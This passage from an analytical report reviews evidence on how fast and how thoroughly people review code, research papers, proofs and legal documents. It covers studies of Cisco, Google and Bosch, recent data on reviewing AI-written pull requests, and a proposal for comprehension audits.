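### The Cisco study

The best-known advice on the speed of tool-based review comes from Smart Bear, which sold a review tool called Code Collaborator. In an article for AgileConnection, Smart Bear describes a study, finished in May 2006, of the team behind Cisco's MeetingPlace conferencing software. For ten months, 50 developers on three continents reviewed every change before adding it to the program. The tool logged the size, person-hours and defects found for each of 2,500 reviews, which covered 3.2 million lines in total.

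Smart Bear advises reviewing no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time, at less than 300 to 500 lines per hour, for at most 60 to 90 minutes. It says a reviewer going faster than 1,000 lines per hour probably isn't looking at the code at all. Cisco's developers don't seem to have worked within these limits. If the 3.2 million lines were all under review, the average review covered 1,280 lines, though a few very large changes may have raised that average considerably.

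The advice is based on defect density, the number of defects found per thousand lines. Density dropped sharply in reviews of more than 200 lines, and it was lower when reviewers read faster. Nobody at Cisco knew how many defects remained, so the yield, or share of defects found, can't be calculated from density.

Density can also fall with size simply because the defect count is divided by more lines. Suppose reviewers log three defects per session and then stop, however long the change is. A 100-line review then has a density of 30 defects per thousand lines, and a 1,000-line review has a density of 3. On a chart, density drops steeply and then flattens out, which looks like a natural limit somewhere in the low hundreds of lines. Yield may also have fallen if the large changes contained ten times as many defects, but they may not have. Sadowski and colleagues report that changes of more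 than about 1,250 lines at Google often consist of automatically generated code or large deletions, where a reviewer would expect few defects per line.

The same problem affects the advice on speed. Conley, in *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, a sceptical blog post on the full study, quotes its finding that 94% of reviews turned up fewer than 20 defects per hour, whatever their size. Smart Bear concluded that the hourly rate is constant, and tells teams to expect about 15. But if the hourly rate is constant, then

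defects per thousand lines = 1,000 × defects per hour ÷ lines per hour

and density has to halve whenever speed doubles. At 15 defects per hour, it falls below the study's average of 32 per thousand lines once the reviewer reads faster than about 470 lines per hour. Smart Bear reports nearly the same threshold, with below-average density in 87% of the reviews faster than 450 lines per hour. Even the 87% is less impressive than it sounds, because 61% of the reviews found no defects at all and so were below average at any speed.

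Reading slowly may still help. If a reviewer really found 15 defects an hour at any speed, reading half as fast would double the number found in the same code, until the defects ran out. But writing up and discussing defects takes time, so finding many of them also makes a review look slower. The Personal Software Process data from the previous section are better evidence, and they suggest a much smaller benefit, with yield rising by 5 to 10 percentage points when a reviewer slows from 400 lines per hour to 200.

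Smart Bear's finding about annotations shows that a low defect density can be hard to interpret. In about 15% of the reviews, the code's authors had added notes explaining their changes, and reviewers found hardly any defects in these reviews. Smart Bear thinks the authors caught their own mistakes while writing the notes. Conley suspects that the notes made reviewers less inclined to disagree. To test these explanations, Smart Bear read a sample of the annotated reviews and saw reviewers arguing with the notes and thinking about other parts of the code. That is decent evidence that the reviewers were paying attention, but it doesn't show how many defects they missed.

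Smart Bear also says that Cisco's reviewers found defects seven times as fast as the average in four studies of traditional inspections. But it used a generous definition of a defect, counting any change to the code that would not have happened without the review. The developers hadn't logged defects reliably, so Smart Bear counted them by reading the discussions in 300 randomly chosen reviews. Its founder, Jason Cohen, told Dr. Dobb's that reviewers commonly ask for a better comment in the code, and that change would count as a defect. Cohen also said that dropping the separate reading and meeting phases saved four hours per review without changing defect density. Smart Bear acknowledges that Cisco held no inspections of the same code for comparison.

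Koopman (2012), who writes about embedded software (software inside machines such as cars), objects that 300 to 500 lines per hour is about twice as fast as it should be. He recommends 100 to 200 lines per hour, for one to two hours at a time. He also thinks teams lose a good deal by skipping the meeting, though he considers lightweight review better than none. He cites only "the data I've seen", but his range fits IBM's rates of 125 to 150 and the Personal Software Process ceiling of 200.

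Part of the disagreement may come from different ways of counting lines. Smart Bear counts every line in a file, while Fagan's figures for IBM exclude comments. If a quarter of a file is comments and blank lines, 400 of Smart Bear's lines contain only 300 lines of code. That still leaves a sizeable gap. One reviewer would need 50 to 100 hours to check the 10,000-line program from the first section at Koopman's range, and 20 to 33 hours at Smart Bear's limits. Since the Cisco data can't show what the faster reviewers missed, Koopman's range is safer for planning when a missed defect would be serious.

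### Change size and review hours at Google

Sadowski and colleagues analysed far more reviews at Google, covering about 9 million changes from January 2014 to July 2016 and more than 25,000 authors and reviewers. The median change was 24 lines long, and more than a tenth touched a single line. Earlier research that they cite found medians of 44 lines at AMD and 263 at Lucent.

Sadowski and colleagues also estimated how long people spent reviewing, which few studies of logs attempt. Google's tool records each time someone opens a change, views the differences, comments or approves. They grouped a developer's actions on one change into a session if each action came within ten minutes of the one before, then added up each developer's sessions over five weeks in autumn 2016. Developers spent an average of 3.2 hours a week reviewing other people's changes, with a median of 2.6. Open-source developers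 had reported 6.4 hours a week in an earlier survey, but people may well overstate their own hours.

The median developer reviewed about four changes a week, so 2.6 hours of review a week is roughly 39 minutes per change. At the median change size of 24 lines, that is 37 lines per hour, much slower than even IBM's inspections. This rate is almost certainly too low, because the median change size doesn't reflect the few large changes that contain many of the lines.

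Small changes take longer per line because the reviewer has to find out what the change is for and look at the code around it, even if only one line is different. Smart Bear recommends spending at least five minutes on a single line, which is at most 12 lines per hour. A planner scheduling reviews of many small changes would do better to budget minutes per change than lines per hour.

Code review also takes the code author's time. *Resolving code review comments with ML* (Frömmgen and Kharatyan, 2023) is the source of the 60 minutes of "shepherding" mentioned in the first section, and it adds that the author's work grows almost in proportion to the number of comments. With the reviewer's 39 minutes, the total is about 100 minutes of human work per change, although the two figures are seven years apart. When an AI agent writes the change, it can presumably do much of the author's share.

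Google's figures don't include yield. When Sadowski and colleagues surveyed 44 engineers about a recently reviewed change, only two said the comments had pointed out a bug. Google introduced code review mainly to make sure other developers could understand the code, so finding few bugs doesn't necessarily mean the reviews failed.

### Why logs rarely contain hours

Code review tools record events such as the request for review, the first comment, the approval and the merge (when the change joins the main program). They usually don't record when someone is reading the code, so most logs show latency, the time between events, but not active review time. Median latency was under 4 hours at Google and 15 to 24 hours in several projects at Microsoft, AMD and Chrome OS, but this difference doesn't show that Google's reviewers read faster.

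Even the session method miscounts review time in both directions. It includes a coffee break if the reviewer returns within ten minutes, and it leaves out fifteen minutes spent studying a difficult function without touching the mouse.

Researchers can use logs to measure coverage as well as latency. Coverage is the share of changes with a recorded review. It helps them find code that nobody looked at, but an approval without comment may reflect an hour of careful reading or a single click. Approvals may also come from automated accounts, which researchers have to remove before counting.

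### Logs as AI writes more of the code

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed logs from a company adopting AI. It analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their output of merged pull requests within a year. Output per active developer had roughly doubled by the tenth month, when the company labelled around 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

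The number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew only by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

These figures suggest a limit on how much careful reviewing people will do, even when they have more to review. The number of pull requests tripled and the share receiving comments fell by about half, so people commented on roughly 1.7 times as many as before. But there were also 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the number per reviewer hardly changed. He et al. found the same in individual records, where the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled.

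AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer than others to get from their first human review to a merge, after adjusting for size and comparing pull requests by the same author in the same month. They also received about 9% more human comments without going through more rounds of revision, which He and colleagues interpret as closer attention from reviewers. The 20% is elapsed time, so the increase in time spent reading may have been larger or smaller. The AI-authored changes may also have been more complicated in ways that length doesn't capture.

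The company's code did not get noticeably worse. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change stayed about the same, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues caution that these measures miss many defects and maintenance problems. The falling share of human reviews may therefore have done harm that hadn't appeared by April 2026.

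Review coverage of AI-written changes can look much lower in open-source projects. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in fairly popular projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. They found that 61% had no recorded review and another 23% had reviews only from AI agents. People left a visible trace on the other 16%. The researchers counted an approval without comment as no review, so people must have looked at more than 16%.

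It would be easy to conclude that people neglect code written by AI. But when Duma and colleagues compared AI-written and human-written pull requests within the same projects, people took part in the review of 30.1% of the AI-written ones and 30.8% of the human-written ones. The low overall figure seems to owe more to the projects in which agents work than to prejudice against their code. (The comparison doesn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes.)

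About a quarter of the human comments on AI-written pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as to fix a failed test, compared with under 2% on human-written ones. Anyone counting comments as evidence of checking would need to leave these instructions out. They also show that some of the author's work is moving to the reviewer, who now has to direct the corrections as well as ask for them.

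Bodkin and colleagues collected similar data from 2,135 code repositories belonging to 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the period from October 2025 to June 2026. The median regular contributor's submissions rose from 6,260 lines per quarter to 17,720. Human reviewers wrote about 4 comments per thousand lines at the start. By June 2026, they wrote 1.82 per thousand lines on pull requests with no sign of AI use and 1.44 on those with detectable AI use.

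Bodkin and colleagues see this as a sign of reduced attention. But comments per thousand lines, like defect density at Cisco, falls whenever changes get longer. Their monthly totals make it possible to separate the effect of reduced attention from that of longer changes. The table covers merged pull requests that a person reviewed and leaves out 42 accounts that submitted changes in bulk.

| Per reviewed pull request | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
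| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average lines changed | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Average human comments | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Comments per thousand lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |

Among pull requests with no detected AI use, the average number of comments fell by about a quarter, while the average length grew by about two thirds. Longer changes therefore explain most of the decline in comments per line. In June 2026, people wrote the same number of comments on a pull request whether or not it showed signs of AI use. The decline in comments per line is still concerning if longer changes contain more defects, but it is weak evidence that reviewers spent less time on each change.

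Review coverage in these repositories held up better than at the company that He and colleagues studied. In June 2026, people reviewed 79% of merged pull requests with no detected AI use, about the same share as in early 2024, and 71% of those with detected AI use. The gap disappears when repositories are weighted by their number of active contributors. Many AI tools leave no trace in the code's history, so the 17% of pull requests with detectable AI use in the second quarter of 2026 is a minimum. The "no AI detected" group surely contains some AI-written code, which blurs all these comparisons.

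GitHub introduced an AI reviewer, Copilot Reviewer, in February 2025. It comments on pull requests, but a maintainer, one of the people who run the project, still makes the final decision. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) compared 689 maintainers who began using it with 1,902 who did not, month by month from March 2024 to February 2026. The adopters went on to review about 10% more pull requests, with about 14% more review comments on each.

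Part of the extra work came from people submitting more pull requests at first, probably because they expected quick feedback. Within months they were submitting fewer than people in projects without the AI reviewer, but submissions from automated accounts kept rising. Pull requests written by people merged slightly faster when Copilot had reviewed them, while those from automated accounts merged more slowly. The slower merging shows little about AI-written code, because nearly all of these accounts followed fixed rules, for example to update software components, and AI agents wrote only 1.7% of the pull requests.

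Xu and colleagues counted pull requests and comments, and measured the time until a merge. A maintainer who handles 10% more pull requests might still spend fewer hours on them if Copilot has already caught the obvious mistakes. Some of the extra comments may also come from Copilot.

Companies that sell software for measuring engineering teams publish much larger datasets. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026), based on two years of data from 22,000 developers, reports that median review time has grown fivefold and that 31% more pull requests are merging without any review. *AI-generated code is creating a code review burden for senior engineers*, also from Faros, explains that neither a person nor an AI agent reviewed these. The 31% is a relative increase, so it could mean a rise from 10% of pull requests to 13%. Faros' *Frequently Asked Questions* says that the findings are specific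 to organisations using its platform. LinearB, a competitor, covers 8.1 million pull requests in its *2026 Software Engineering Benchmarks Report* (2026) and also says that AI has exposed new challenges in review. Both companies sell products to customers worried about these problems. Their reports agree with the independent studies that review is under strain, but the fivefold rise in review time is not a sound basis for estimating reading hours.

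### Auditing what people understood

Logs can't show whether anyone understood a change, so Bodkin and colleagues propose asking the people responsible. In their "comprehension audits", independent auditors at an AI company choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a new component, and study its code and records. They then call in the people responsible at short notice, for a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes, to explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail, without an AI system answering for them. At least one person must answer adequately about each important aspect. Otherwise, the company may not release anything that depends on the work until the team has fixed the problem.

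An illustrative case in the paper shows what such an audit could add. A team has a system that runs AI training experiments and automatically passes on the best result. Its logs look healthy, with a review of every pull request and normal latency. The team leader tells the auditors that the system excludes unfinished runs from the ranking. A colleague then opens the code and finds that it fills in missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could rank first, though nobody in the room knows whether one ever has.

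The audits rely on sampling, so their cost doesn't have to grow with the volume of code. If a share *p* of all pieces of work would fail, the chance that *n* randomly chosen audits include at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a quarter of the work would fail an audit, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 10% would fail, the same chance takes 44 audits, and at 5% it takes 90. With two auditors and three contributors in each ninety-minute meeting, 17 audits would take about 128 person-hours of meetings. Preparation would probably take far more time, because the auditors need to know the system about as well as a new team member would.

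With that budget, auditors would have a good chance of discovering that a company has lost track of much of its own code. They could not certify the thousands of changes they never opened, and a team can understand its work thoroughly and still make a mistake. The idea is untested, and Bodkin and colleagues call for a trial at a leading AI company to refine the grading.

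## Experiments on how many errors careful readers find

Inspection records and tool logs don't show how many defects reviewers missed. To measure this, researchers can take a piece of work they believe is sound, insert a known number of mistakes, and give it to readers who haven't been told what the mistakes are. They can then directly measure the yield, which is the share of those mistakes that the readers find.

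Planted errors may be easier or harder to notice than accidental ones, and because professionals' time is expensive, the tasks are short or the participants are students. Some experiments on reviewing don't plant any errors, and others don't count how many of the planted errors participants found. These can still show which way of organising a review works better, but they don't measure yield.

### Adding reviewers at Lucent

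Porter and colleagues ran a randomised experiment at Lucent to test whether adding reviewers helps reviews find more defects. This experiment is the source of the 22 person-hours per thousand lines mentioned earlier. For 18 months from June 1994, they varied the inspections of a compiler with more than 55,000 new lines of C++, which a Lucent team was writing for the company's telephone-switch programmers.

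Each time a programmer finished a unit of about 300 lines, the researchers chose the inspection procedure at random. The unit got one, two or four reviewers besides its author, working as one team or split into two. When there were two teams, some authors had to fix the defects the first team found before the second team started. The researchers also picked the reviewers at random, mostly from a pool of 11 experienced developers. They recorded 88 inspections. Ordinary records don't allow a fair comparison, because managers may give the riskiest code to the largest teams.

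The code was going into a real product, so nobody planted errors in it. Porter and colleagues compared the number of defects found per thousand lines, relying on the random assignment to spread the defects evenly. This can show that one procedure finds more defects than another, but not what share of the defects either one finds.

Teams of two found as many defects per thousand lines as teams of four. Single reviewers found fewer, and the researchers dropped that option after seven inspections to protect the product. Dividing four reviewers into two teams of two didn't help, and neither did having a second team of two inspect a unit after the first. The paper's abstract says the procedures made no significant difference to detection, but that leaves out the result for single reviewers.

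Taken at face value, these results suggest using a second reviewer but not a third or fourth. An inspection by the author and two reviewers takes 40% less total time than one by the author and four reviewers, if everyone spends equally long on it. Smaller teams didn't finish sooner, though. The typical wait from the request to the meeting was about ten working days for nearly every procedure. It doubled when two teams of two worked in sequence with repairs in between, although only four inspections ran that way.

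The detailed results are hard to reconcile with the finding that two reviewers are enough. During preparation, members of four-person teams each found about as many defects as members of two-person teams, and teammates rarely found the same ones, so four reviewers should have brought nearly twice as many defects to the meeting as two. Porter and colleagues noticed that larger teams rejected more of the reported problems at the meeting, and suspected that some of the rejected problems were real defects.

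The experiment may also have been too small to detect the benefit of a larger team. Only 13 inspections used a single team of four, and an inspection that found defects at the median rate of 12 per thousand lines would find only three or four in a 300-line unit. The researchers had used simulations to estimate the smallest difference they could detect, but their simulated code contained at least 53 defects per thousand lines. The real code had that many only if the typical inspection missed more than three quarters of them. There is therefore a reasonably good case for a second reviewer, but only a weak one against a third and fourth.

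### Planted defects at Bosch

Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich (1999) measured yield in *An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading*. In 1998 they ran a training course on inspection for 60 professional developers at Bosch Telecom in Germany, 20 at a time. Each developer read two modules of the company's own C code, each between 375 and 915 lines long, with a specification of what each module should do.

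Before each run, someone who knew the code well inserted defects of the kind that testing usually finds and a compiler wouldn't catch. If a developer found a real defect that nobody had planted, the researchers added it to the list and marked everyone's answers again. Each module ended up with 8 to 16 known defects. The developers could read for as long as they liked.

The course taught two ways of reading. One used a one-page checklist of 27 questions, such as whether every array index stays within its bounds. The other, perspective-based reading, gave each person a role with written instructions:

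- The code analyst works out what each function does, starting with the simplest, writes it down and compares it with the specification.
- The tester invents test cases for each function and traces the code by hand to see whether it would pass.

Every developer used the checklist on one module and either the analyst or the tester role on the other. The researchers then formed random pairs of one analyst and one tester and counted the defects each pair had found between them before meeting.

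The pairs found an average of 58% to 78% of the known defects, depending on the run and the method. Pairs using perspectives did better in all three runs. The size of the advantage in the table is calculated from the effect sizes that Laitenberger and colleagues report, and the reading rates are calculated from the average times and module lengths.

| Run | Average module, lines | Checklist, minutes per reader | Perspectives, minutes per reader | Checklist, lines per hour | Perspectives, lines per hour | Extra yield with perspectives |
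| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 501 | 115 | 146 | 261 | 206 | 13 points |
| Second | 791 | 119 | 133 | 399 | 358 | 9 points |
| Third | 501 | 168 | 151 | 179 | 200 | 15 points |

The advantage in the second run could be due to chance, but the three runs together are clear evidence that using perspectives helps developers find more errors. The advantage probably came more from what developers did while reading than from how long they read. Developers using perspectives took 26% longer in the first run, but in the third they were slightly faster than with the checklist and still found more errors.

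This kind of reading also took fairly little time. Two readers spent 5 to 11 person-hours per thousand lines before their meeting, compared with 16 for two people preparing at IBM's rate. A pair spent 28 to 60 minutes of combined reading time per defect found. Bosch estimated that finding and fixing a defect during integration testing, when the parts of the system first run together, cost 5,000 Deutschmarks.

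If the two readers in a pair miss defects independently, a joint yield of 58% to 78% means that each would find about 35% to 53% alone. The upper end is close to the yield of just over half that Kemerer and Paulk found among programmers who checked their own code slowly.

Between them, the five or so pairs using perspectives found every known defect in three of the six modules and all but one in the other three. Different pairs must therefore have missed different defects, so adding readers would have kept raising the total. This is another reason to doubt that two reviewers are always enough, at least when a missed defect would be serious.

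Everyday reviewers would probably do worse than the Bosch developers, who were on a course about finding defects and knew they would see their results on the third day. The developers also had an error-free specification to compare the code with. No group read in its usual way, so the experiment can't show how much either method improves on ordinary review. Teams may also resist the better method, since 34 of the 60 developers found the checklist easiest to use and only 11 chose perspectives.

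The value of meetings is less clear. At Lucent, 30% of the defects first came up when the team met, which supports Koopman's view that teams lose something by skipping the meeting. But the pairs at Bosch found hardly anything new when they met, and Porter and colleagues cite an earlier study of 50 design inspections in which about 5% of the defects were first found at the meeting.

### Findings that a yield leaves out

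Experiments nearly always plant defects that make a program behave wrongly, but most of the defects reviewers report don't visibly affect its behavior. Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, classified 388 defects from nine industrial reviews and 371 from 23 student reviews. Three quarters of them, such as misleading names and duplicated passages, made the code harder to understand or change without changing what the program visibly did.

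The Lucent inspections had a similar mix. Only 18% of the issues recorded at the meetings were defects in how the program worked, while 60% concerned readability or coding standards. The other 22% were false alarms that led to no change. Excluding the false alarms, 77% of the issues didn't affect the program's behaviour, almost the same as the figure from Mäntylä and Lassenius.

A reviewer who finds few planted defects may therefore have made many useful comments that the experiment didn't count. Such comments are more useful the longer people will keep working on the code, and of very little use for a script that someone will run once and delete. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an experiment with two programs that did the same thing. Adding a feature took 28% longer in the program with the poorer structure, and fixing errors took 36% longer.

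Yield also doesn't account for the time spent on false alarms. When the Lucent reviewers prepared alone, only 13% of the issues they wrote down turned out to be defects in how the program worked, and about half were false alarms. Someone has to read and dismiss those, so an estimate of review time that covers only reading the material is too low.

### Code that reviewers think an AI wrote

The reviewers at Lucent and Bosch knew that people had written the code. Two experiments from 2026 misled reviewers about who wrote the code to test whether they behave differently when they think an AI did.

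In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) used an eye tracker to record where 32 software practitioners looked while they reviewed four short Python files. The participants came from 20 organisations and had seven years of experience on average. The researchers took the code from versions of two popular open-source projects that predated October 2021, so that no AI system had written any of it. They inserted faults, such as a wrong variable or function call.

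In two of the four files, a comment marked certain passages as the output of an AI tool and gave the prompt that had supposedly produced them. Other participants saw the same passages without the comment, so any consistent difference in how people read the code must have come from the comment.

Participants looked at labelled passages for longer if the code was at all complicated. They spent about 15 seconds (60%) longer on one 25-line passage and about 5 seconds (a third) longer on a six-line passage with nested conditions. The label made hardly any difference to the time they spent on very simple passages. It also didn't change how far participants' eyes jumped from one point to the next. Khojah and colleagues treat short jumps as a sign of close reading, and conclude that participants spent more time on the labelled code without reviewing it more thoroughly.

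This conclusion goes further than the data. Someone who reads a passage twice may make jumps of the same length as someone who reads it once, and could easily notice more. Counting the faults that participants found would have helped settle the question, but the researchers chose not to, and told participants that their performance wouldn't be assessed. They cite an earlier eye-tracking study in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs, but people may also look longer at a bug because they have found it.

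Participants had at most ten minutes per file, and the files averaged 77 lines, so even those who used all the time had to read at about 460 lines per hour. The Personal Software Process limit is 200 lines per hour, less than half that rate.

The interviews afterwards may be more useful to people who review AI-written code. Twelve of the 32 participants said they looked for different things in the labelled passages. Those who trusted AI tended to look for untidy or inconsistent code, while those who didn't tended to check the logic. Fourteen used the prompt, and some of them checked the code against it as a specification. If teams kept their prompts, reviewers of AI-written code could have something like the specifications the Bosch developers had.

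*Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, 2026) studied which patches reviewers prefer. Participants had up to 75 minutes to examine four real security flaws in Java programs, each with two alternative patches. For each flaw, they chose the patch they preferred and explained why. AI models had written all eight patches, but the researchers then told participants that a person had written one patch in each pair and an AI the other, and let them change their choices.

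The researchers kept 93 responses, 79 from master's students and 14 from professionals. Participants switched to the other patch in 17% of cases when told that an AI had written the one they chose, compared with 6% when told that a person had. The students account for this difference, since the professionals switched in 2 of 28 cases either way. With so few professionals, the experiment can't rule out a similar bias among them. Most participants didn't seem to care much who the author was, and more than 70% of the final explanations didn't mention it.

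This experiment doesn't measure yield either, because the researchers had tested every patch and checked by hand that it worked. Some participants still thought they saw faults. One rejected a patch because they thought it could probably be bypassed, which was a false alarm unless the researchers had missed something. A reviewer who distrusts AI-written code may reject good work as well as catch bad work, and an experiment that counts only planted errors would not show the good work rejected.

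The security experiment also suggests how carelessly some people review when little depends on the result. The questionnaire included eight simple questions about the patches, such as how many methods the resulting code contained. Of the 119 people who let the researchers use their answers, 26 got at least five of the eight wrong, and the researchers discarded their responses. All 26 were students, who could earn bonus points for taking part.

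### Weaknesses planted in research papers

Medical journals have run larger experiments with planted errors than software companies have. In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports*, Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) added eight weaknesses to a paper that the British Medical Journal had already accepted. They sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers, and the 221 who returned a report mentioned two of the eight weaknesses on average. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor asking reviewers to sign their reports changed the number found.

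In *What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect, and Does Training Improve Their Ability to Detect Them?*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) tested whether training helps reviewers find more errors. They sent 607 reviewers for the same journal three papers in turn, each with nine major and five minor errors in its methods. Reviewers found an average of 2.6 of the nine major errors in the first paper, which they reviewed before any training, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training had only a small effect.

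Reviewers found so few errors partly because of what journals ask them to do. A reviewer who has found two fatal flaws has enough to recommend rejection and no strong reason to list the other seven. But that can't be the whole explanation, because reviewers who did not recommend rejection found fewer errors than those who did. Many of them were apparently willing to let a badly flawed paper go forward because they hadn't noticed what was wrong with it.

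Anyone who asks an expert to check an AI-written research report should therefore not expect an ordinary referee's reading to find most of the errors. The Bosch results suggest giving readers more specific tasks, such as having one recalculate the figures and another compare each conclusion with the evidence. Neither journal experiment tested this approach.

### Whether mathematicians agree about short proofs

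Experiments on proofs usually ask whether the whole argument is valid, since a single bad step can invalidate a proof. In *How Mathematicians Determine if an Argument Is a Valid Proof*, Weber (2008) watched eight mathematicians judge whether short arguments were valid. Besides checking steps formally, they sometimes reasoned informally or tried a claim on a few examples to see whether it seemed to hold.

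Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, recorded the eye movements of mathematicians and undergraduates as they checked proofs. The mathematicians looked back and forth between neighbouring lines more often than the students, presumably to work out how each line followed from the one before. The mathematicians still sometimes disagreed about whether a short argument was valid.

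A larger study, *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs* (Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues, 2013), found the same kind of disagreement. The 109 research mathematicians in the study judged an argument from undergraduate calculus. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. Most of those who accepted it did not change their verdict after seeing an objection that other mathematicians had raised.

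The people who accepted the argument seem to have had a different standard for how much a proof may leave to the reader. If they had just overlooked a gap, many of them would probably have changed their minds when someone pointed it out. Mathematicians who disagree about whether a gap is an error will also disagree about how many errors a proof contains, which makes yield hard to define for proofs. A planner can reduce this problem by telling the referee in advance how much detail the proof must contain.

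### Yield and time across the three materials

Developers appear to find a larger share of planted errors than medical reviewers do, but part of the gap arises because the developer figures are for pairs and the medical figures are for individuals.

| Material | Planted or known errors | Share found | Share found by one reader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C modules (Laitenberger and colleagues) | 8–16 per module | 58–78% by pairs | 35–53%, if misses are independent |
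| Medical paper (Godlee and colleagues) | 8 | 25% | 25% |
| Medical papers (Schroter and colleagues) | 9 major per paper | 29–33% | 29–33% |
| Short proofs (Weber; Inglis and Alcock) | no agreed number | not measured | not measured |

If two medical reviewers each find 30% of the errors and their misses are independent, together they would find 51%, which is not far below the weakest result at Bosch. The remaining difference may come more from the task than from the material. The developers were looking for defects and had a specification known to be correct, while the reviewers were judging whether a paper deserved publication.

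None of these experiments measured how many more errors people find with an extra hour of reading, because the researchers either set no time limit or gave everyone the same one. Where there was no limit, people who read for longer may have been more careful, or may have been struggling with the code, so their results don't isolate the effect of time. The programmers' records that Kemerer and Paulk analysed are still the best evidence that people find more errors when they read slowly, even though nobody assigned the speeds at random. An experiment that gave half of the readers one hour and the other half three would be fairly easy to run, and more useful to a planner than another comparison of checklists.

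The tasks were also much shorter than the reviews a planner has to schedule. The Bosch developers read for two or three hours per module. At their pace, two people would need 50 to 112 person-hours in total to read the 10,000-line program from the first section, or one to three working weeks each at four task hours a day. Their yield might fall as they got tired or rise as they learned how the program worked, and an afternoon's experiment can't show which.

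Apart from the Lucent inspections, these experiments also had low stakes, because a missed error did no harm to any product or patient. People who will be held responsible for a failure may read more carefully than volunteers, but they may also have less time and no reason to suspect an error.

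## Speed and consistency in legal document review

In the discovery stage of an American lawsuit, each side can demand documents related to the case, and the other side has to hand them over. A large company may hold millions of e-mails and files that could qualify, and its lawyers traditionally open each one to decide whether it is relevant. They also look for privileged documents, such as confidential legal advice, which the company may withhold.

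Law firms watch the speed of document review closely because clients usually pay for it by the hour and the bills can be large. When the telephone company Verizon bought its rival MCI, the US Justice Department asked for documents, and 225 lawyers spent about four months reviewing 1.6 million. The review cost $13.6 million, or $8.50 per document, according to Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot (2009), in *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery*.

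*Where the Money Goes* (2012), a RAND study by Nicholas Pace and Laura Zakaras, examined what eight very large companies spent on producing electronic documents in 57 cases. Review typically accounted for about 73% of those costs, processing for 19% and collection for 8%. RAND warns that these companies and cases don't represent all litigation.

### Documents per hour

Budgets tend to assume about 50 documents per hour. Cole, in an article for the law firm Foley & Lardner, gives 50 to 60 as the industry standard. *How Case Teams Can Meet Tight Deadlines*, a case study from the review software company DISCO, assumes 40 for contract lawyers, whom firms hire for a single job, and 50 for a company's own lawyers. Some managers demand more. In ABA Journal's *Lawyer's Lament*, a contract lawyer complains about an e-mail telling the team to review about 80 an hour when everyone was doing less than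 half that.

Researchers who timed reviewers found lower speeds. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) is an annual event where research groups test search methods on shared document collections. In 2008, its volunteer reviewers, mostly law students, averaged 21.5 documents per hour.

In *Accuracy, Agreement, Speed, and Perceived Difficulty of Users' Relevance Judgments for E-Discovery* (2011), Jianqiang Wang timed four law students and four library students at the University at Buffalo as each judged 100 TREC documents on each of four topics. They averaged 28.5 documents per hour, but individual speeds on a topic ranged from 13 to 83. The law students were only slightly faster than the library students. Both groups were much faster on a topic whose instructions listed key terms, at 43 documents per hour compared with 24 to 27 on the others.

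A few documents took up much of the time. On the topic that most of the students found hardest, every student spent three minutes or less on each of more than 60 of the 100 documents, but some documents took over ten minutes. Most of the slow ones were long. An average speed is therefore a poor guide to how long a collection with a different mix of documents will take.

Logikcull's *Court says, at $800 an hour, snail-paced doc review won't cut it*, a blog post from another software company, shows how much document length affects review speed. Senior lawyers in a case against Facebook asked to be paid for nearly 100 hours spent on 1,455 documents, and the judge allowed 67 hours. The allowed time works out to only 22 documents per hour, but the documents averaged eight pages, which makes 174 pages per hour.

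RAND found claims of unassisted review speeds of up to about 100 documents per hour, or 36 seconds each. A trained speed reader can skim about 1,000 words a minute with roughly 50% comprehension. At that rate, 36 seconds is enough to skim 600 words, or about a page and a half, with no time left for a decision. RAND saw little room for people to go faster.

Companies that sell software for grouping similar documents claimed review speeds of 200, 300 or 500 documents per hour. RAND thought this possible only if lawyers routinely applied one decision to dozens or hundreds of documents at once. Figures like these can also include documents that nobody read. DISCO reports an "effective" speed of 121 documents per hour on a job where its software had identified 86% of the relevant documents after people reviewed 44% of the collection. If the reviewers stopped there, they were reading about 53 documents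 per hour.

Grouping documents may still help a lot. Cole's contract lawyers were reviewing fewer than 30 documents per hour in date order. The project manager gave half of them batches sorted by e-mail conversation and topic, and within two days they were reviewing more than 60 per hour, while the others stayed at around 30. The reviewers said they were faster because they only had to think about one topic at a time. Second-level reviewers didn't overturn more of the decisions than before, though people who can see an earlier decision may go along with it.

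| Reviewers | Documents per hour | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TREC volunteers (Roitblat and colleagues) | 21.5 | Measured |
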